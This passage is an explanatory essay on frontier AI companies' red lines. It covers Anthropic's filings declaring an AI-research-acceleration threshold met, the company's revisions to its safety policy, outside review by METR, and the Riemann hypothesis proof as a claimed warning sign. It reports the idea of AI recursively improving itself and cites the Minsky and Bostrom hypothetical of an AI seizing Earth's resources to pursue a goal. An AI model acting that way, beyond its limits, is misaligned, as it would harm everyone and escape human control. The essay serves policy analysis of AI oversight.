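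Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it described the issue in a series of stock market filings. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The company believed, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold by itself. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research.

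The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. This makes sense, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research that caused it is already over. But outsiders can't check the expectation. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

Anthropic had finished one of the planned responses before it declared the line crossed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for attacking its own safeguards. The system was meant to match or beat everything that outside participants could find for rewards. On the other planned responses, Anthropic said in its November filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports.

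It is also unclear whether the announcement triggers every duty in the policy. The policy requires outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the line, but Anthropic's announcement was about models it had not yet built.

### Why companies revise, and what critics reply

One of the best-supported reasons Anthropic gives for its revisions is the limitations of its tests. A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. In 2024, Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance because such tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified.

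Ideas about the threats changed too. Anthropic had chosen a model's ability to copy itself as an early threshold, partly to have something in place while it learned more. It later concluded that this ability, at the level first considered, did not require stronger safeguards. Informed people still disagreed about this, since the scientists in Beijing had put unapproved copying on their own list only seven months before Anthropic made the change.

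Other revisions made the rules easier to follow. After its first year, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that short deadlines led to rushed work. That may be true, but the same delay would also no longer break the rule.

The most important reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies went ahead, the world could be less safe. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that in June Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Neither condition helps much in a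 close race with a careless rival, when a unilateral line would matter most.

GovAI, an AI policy research group, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. It adds that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's first one, so how Anthropic treats its own rules may influence theirs.

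Critics reply that a line offers little protection if a company moves it when its models get close. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a line in a seemingly harmless way, its developer will change the line or find another way to ignore the event. He wants companies to honor a line even when they believe the case should not count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to make strict ones. But he thinks they should need a much stronger reason to do so when a particular event is about to trigger the rule.

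Hindsight bias can make the original red line look naive by the time a model approaches it, because the developers know that earlier models caused no catastrophe. They may be right that it was naive, but they would probably think so even if the danger were real and had not yet caused harm.

Anthropic revised its red line for AI research in July and declared the revised line crossed four months later, so if it made the revision to avoid a crossing, the revision failed. Critics have a better case about the company's response. Anthropic weakened its commitment to stop nine months before it announced the crossing, when it was already struggling to rule out that it had crossed the earlier line.

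A revision made when a model is close to a red line can also make the rules stricter, and critics have little reason to object to that. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports, quoting the November 2 filing, that Anthropic was considering a change to keep the development of advanced models under human control.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

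Some red lines exist only in informal discussion. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that over three decades people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Hindsight bias could easily distort memories of what people used to say, so the claim needs dated texts to support it, but the statement as Mowshowitz quotes it cites none.

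In 2024, Andrew Sutherland warned that such an AI would bring worse problems than mathematicians losing their jobs. His warning supports the claim, but it was only two years old.

Older writing on AI risk uses the Riemann hypothesis differently. A leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credits Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, with the idea that an AI trying to solve it might seize all of Earth's resources to build computers. Nick Bostrom used a similar example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Both examples illustrate the danger of an AI pursuing a harmless-sounding goal without limit, rather than treating a proof as a sign that other AI systems have become dangerous.

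Texts from just before the proof are mixed. In the summer of 2026, a reader commenting on *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order* predicted that an AI proof would attract very wide attention, but did not call it a sign of danger. That August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* listed Claude's earlier attempt on the hypothesis among results that showed both AI's power and its limits.

These texts show that people regarded a proof as a major milestone before it happened. They do not show that it was the warning sign named most often, or that people had used it as one for thirty years, though other texts might.

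Yudkowsky had himself argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that such a sign might not work, because no single event would make everyone agree that it was time to act. The reaction to the proof fits that view, since Yudkowsky compared the proof to enriched uranium and Gary Marcus compared it to Deep Blue.

Nobody had committed in advance to a response if the hypothesis was proved. Ten days after the proof, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits and Anthropic delayed training, but neither company had promised to take these steps.

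A real commitment would have needed a sentence such as "If an AI system supplies the decisive steps of a verified proof, we will not start a larger training run until outside reviewers have examined our safeguards." Even then, someone would have had to define "decisive."

### What makes a line harder to move

An outside judge helps most when the company has something to lose from the answer. METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but its independence had limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. Anthropic could also edit the draft of METR's summary on Mythos 5.2, although METR approved the final text.

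Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These evaluators would have more power if Anthropic also had to accept their conclusions, but under the current policy outside reviewers comment and Anthropic makes the decision.

Published tests let other people see whether a model has crossed a line, but they become less informative over time, and details of a weapons test could help an attacker. A company can prepare by stating what it will do when a test can no longer show whether a model has crossed the line. The safest rule is to assume that it has, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with biological weapons in 2025. If the company instead assumes that it hasn't, the line gets weaker as models get better at the tests.

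Fixing the point of comparison also helps. If a company compares each new model with what people can already do using last year's models, each may add little while the total increase becomes very large. OpenAI avoided this by comparing new models with the tools of 2021. Anthropic similarly defines its threshold for new biological weapons against a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023.

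Anthropic's changelog is a good example of a written record of changes. It gives reasons for most of them, including an admission that the line on AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the entry for the February 2026 rewrite is two sentences long and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. A more useful entry would give the old and new wording, how close the company's best model was to the old line, and whether that model would have crossed it.

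The policy also lets Anthropic publish a change on the day it takes effect. A company could instead announce any relaxation of a rule 90 days in advance, which would give outsiders time to object, and keep the old rule for models already in training. Stricter rules could still take effect immediately.
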